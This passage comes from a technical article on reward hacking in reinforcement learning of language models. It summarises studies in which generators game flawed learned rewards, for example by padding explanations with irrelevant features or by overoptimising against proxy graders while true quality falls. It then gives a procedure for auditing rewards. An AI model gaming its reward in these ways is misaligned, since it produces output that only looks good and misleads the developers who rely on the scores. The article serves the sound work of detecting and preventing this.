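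Pang and colleagues wanted to show that such failures can happen, and for the Sudoku experiments they chose the KL penalty that gave the highest learned reward. The results therefore don't show how common the problem is.

#### The direction of the errors

*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an audit can predict failures like these. The generator explains why an access-control rule allowed or blocked a request by naming the features of the request that determined the decision. A program can compute those features exactly, so the true quality of every explanation is known.

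Before training, the researchers used each flawed reward to score prepared explanations, some accurate, some incomplete and some padded with irrelevant features. The selection error is the share of pairs in which the worse explanation scores higher, with ties counting as half. The accuracy formula above counts a tie as a full error, so selection error and accuracy add up to one only when there are no ties.

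One reward checked only that the named features were enough to settle the decision, so it did not penalize irrelevant features. Its selection error was 20.8 per cent. During training, this reward reached 0.940 while true quality fell from 0.731 to 0.667, and explanations ended up citing eight features when only three mattered. Another reward checked only whether the explanation stated the right decision. Its selection error was 50.4 per cent, no better than chance, but true quality ended at 0.714, within sampling noise of its starting value. Nearly all the sampled explanations received the maximum reward, so in 137 of 150 steps the reward did not vary and the generator learned nothing.

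The reward with the lower selection error did more damage than the one whose selection error was at chance level. Under the first reward, unlike the second, the generator could easily raise its score by padding. Arunkumar and colleagues therefore also record whether a reward's scores are too high or too low on average. In their original comparison, rewards that scored too high did about twice as much harm for the same selection error. The reward that ignored padding also did harm in all ten replication runs, by more than two standard errors in seven of them, but the amount of harm varied too much to predict.

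### Agreement with an expert on the generator's own outputs

Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, measure a reward on the outputs it will actually have to judge. In one of their settings, Qwen3-8B writes short stories, a second copy of the same model scores them as the proxy reward, and the much stronger Claude Opus 4.1 stands in for a human expert. Their main statistic is the correlation between the proxy's and the expert's advantages, computed within each prompt and then averaged:

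$$\rho=\mathbb{E}_x\!\left[\frac{\mathbb{E}_y[A_{\text{expert}}\,A_{\text{proxy}}\mid x]}{\sigma(A_{\text{expert}}\mid x)\,\sigma(A_{\text{proxy}}\mid x)}\right].$$

By the covariance identity, positive agreement suggests that the first small step of training will improve the expert's score. Ye and Benton needed about 1,000 samples to measure the correlation with little noise.

The statistic was most useful for comparing rewards of the same kind. Among proxies that used different written marking guides, those with higher initial agreement usually trained better generators. The statistic was less reliable for comparing different kinds of reward. Proxies given a few of the expert's marked examples could reach high agreement, but the generator overoptimised against them sooner than against proxies that used marking guides. In some later rounds of training, the expert's score fell even though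 the correlation was positive.

Ye and Benton also fine-tuned proxies on the expert's judgements. One proxy learned only to predict the expert's numerical score, while another learned from the same number of judgements to reproduce the expert's written assessment and then the score. The score-only proxy failed within 200 steps in every round. Each update with fresh scores restored its agreement with the expert, but the agreement dropped again as the generator changed. The proxy trained on full assessments stayed reliable for longer and eventually gave the same improvement as training directly on the expert's scores. A check just after an update would have shown good agreement for the score-only proxy too, so the speed of the decline is at least as important as the starting value. The study ran only one or two seeds per method, and its expert was a language model.

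*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) reports the same decline on a summarisation task. Proxy reward models with 1 billion and 2.8 billion parameters started with similar accuracy, but the smaller one lost accuracy much faster as the generator trained.

### A procedure for checking a reward

These results suggest the following checks before training starts:

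1. Draw outputs from the starting generator, using the prompts planned for training. Ye and Benton's 50 prompts with 16 outputs each are a reasonable minimum.
2. Score every output with the learned reward and with the most trustworthy quality measure available.
3. For each prompt, compute the pairwise accuracy, the reward variance and the covariance between reward and quality, then average over prompts. Put competing rewards on a common scale first. If the training algorithm divides rewards by their standard deviation, divide the covariance by it as well.
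4. Count the prompts for which all outputs get nearly the same reward, since they will teach the generator very little.
5. Read the outputs with the highest rewards, and the written reasons if the reward model gives any.
6. Edit some outputs to be padded, repetitive, very short or confidently wrong, and check whether their rewards go up.

The edited outputs matter because even 800 random outputs can easily contain no examples of a rare flaw. If several rewards are being compared, the final comparison should also use fresh samples, because the winner of a noisy comparison tends to look better than it is.

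During training, the developer should repeat the first five checks on new outputs from later checkpoints. A fall in accuracy or covariance is a reason to collect new labels or stop training, even if the learned reward is still rising. The developer should also measure average quality at each checkpoint, because it can fall while the correlation is positive. Ye and Benton used about 100 expert judgements per checkpoint for this. After any update to the reward model, the developer should measure agreement immediately and again some steps later.

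Some effects of a learned reward appear only in training. A short pilot run shows whether the reward soon gives every output the maximum score, and whether the reward model suits the model the generator was derived from. It takes several full-length runs with the planned algorithm and settings to find out how long quality keeps rising, which rare outputs eventually dominate, and how much the result varies between seeds.
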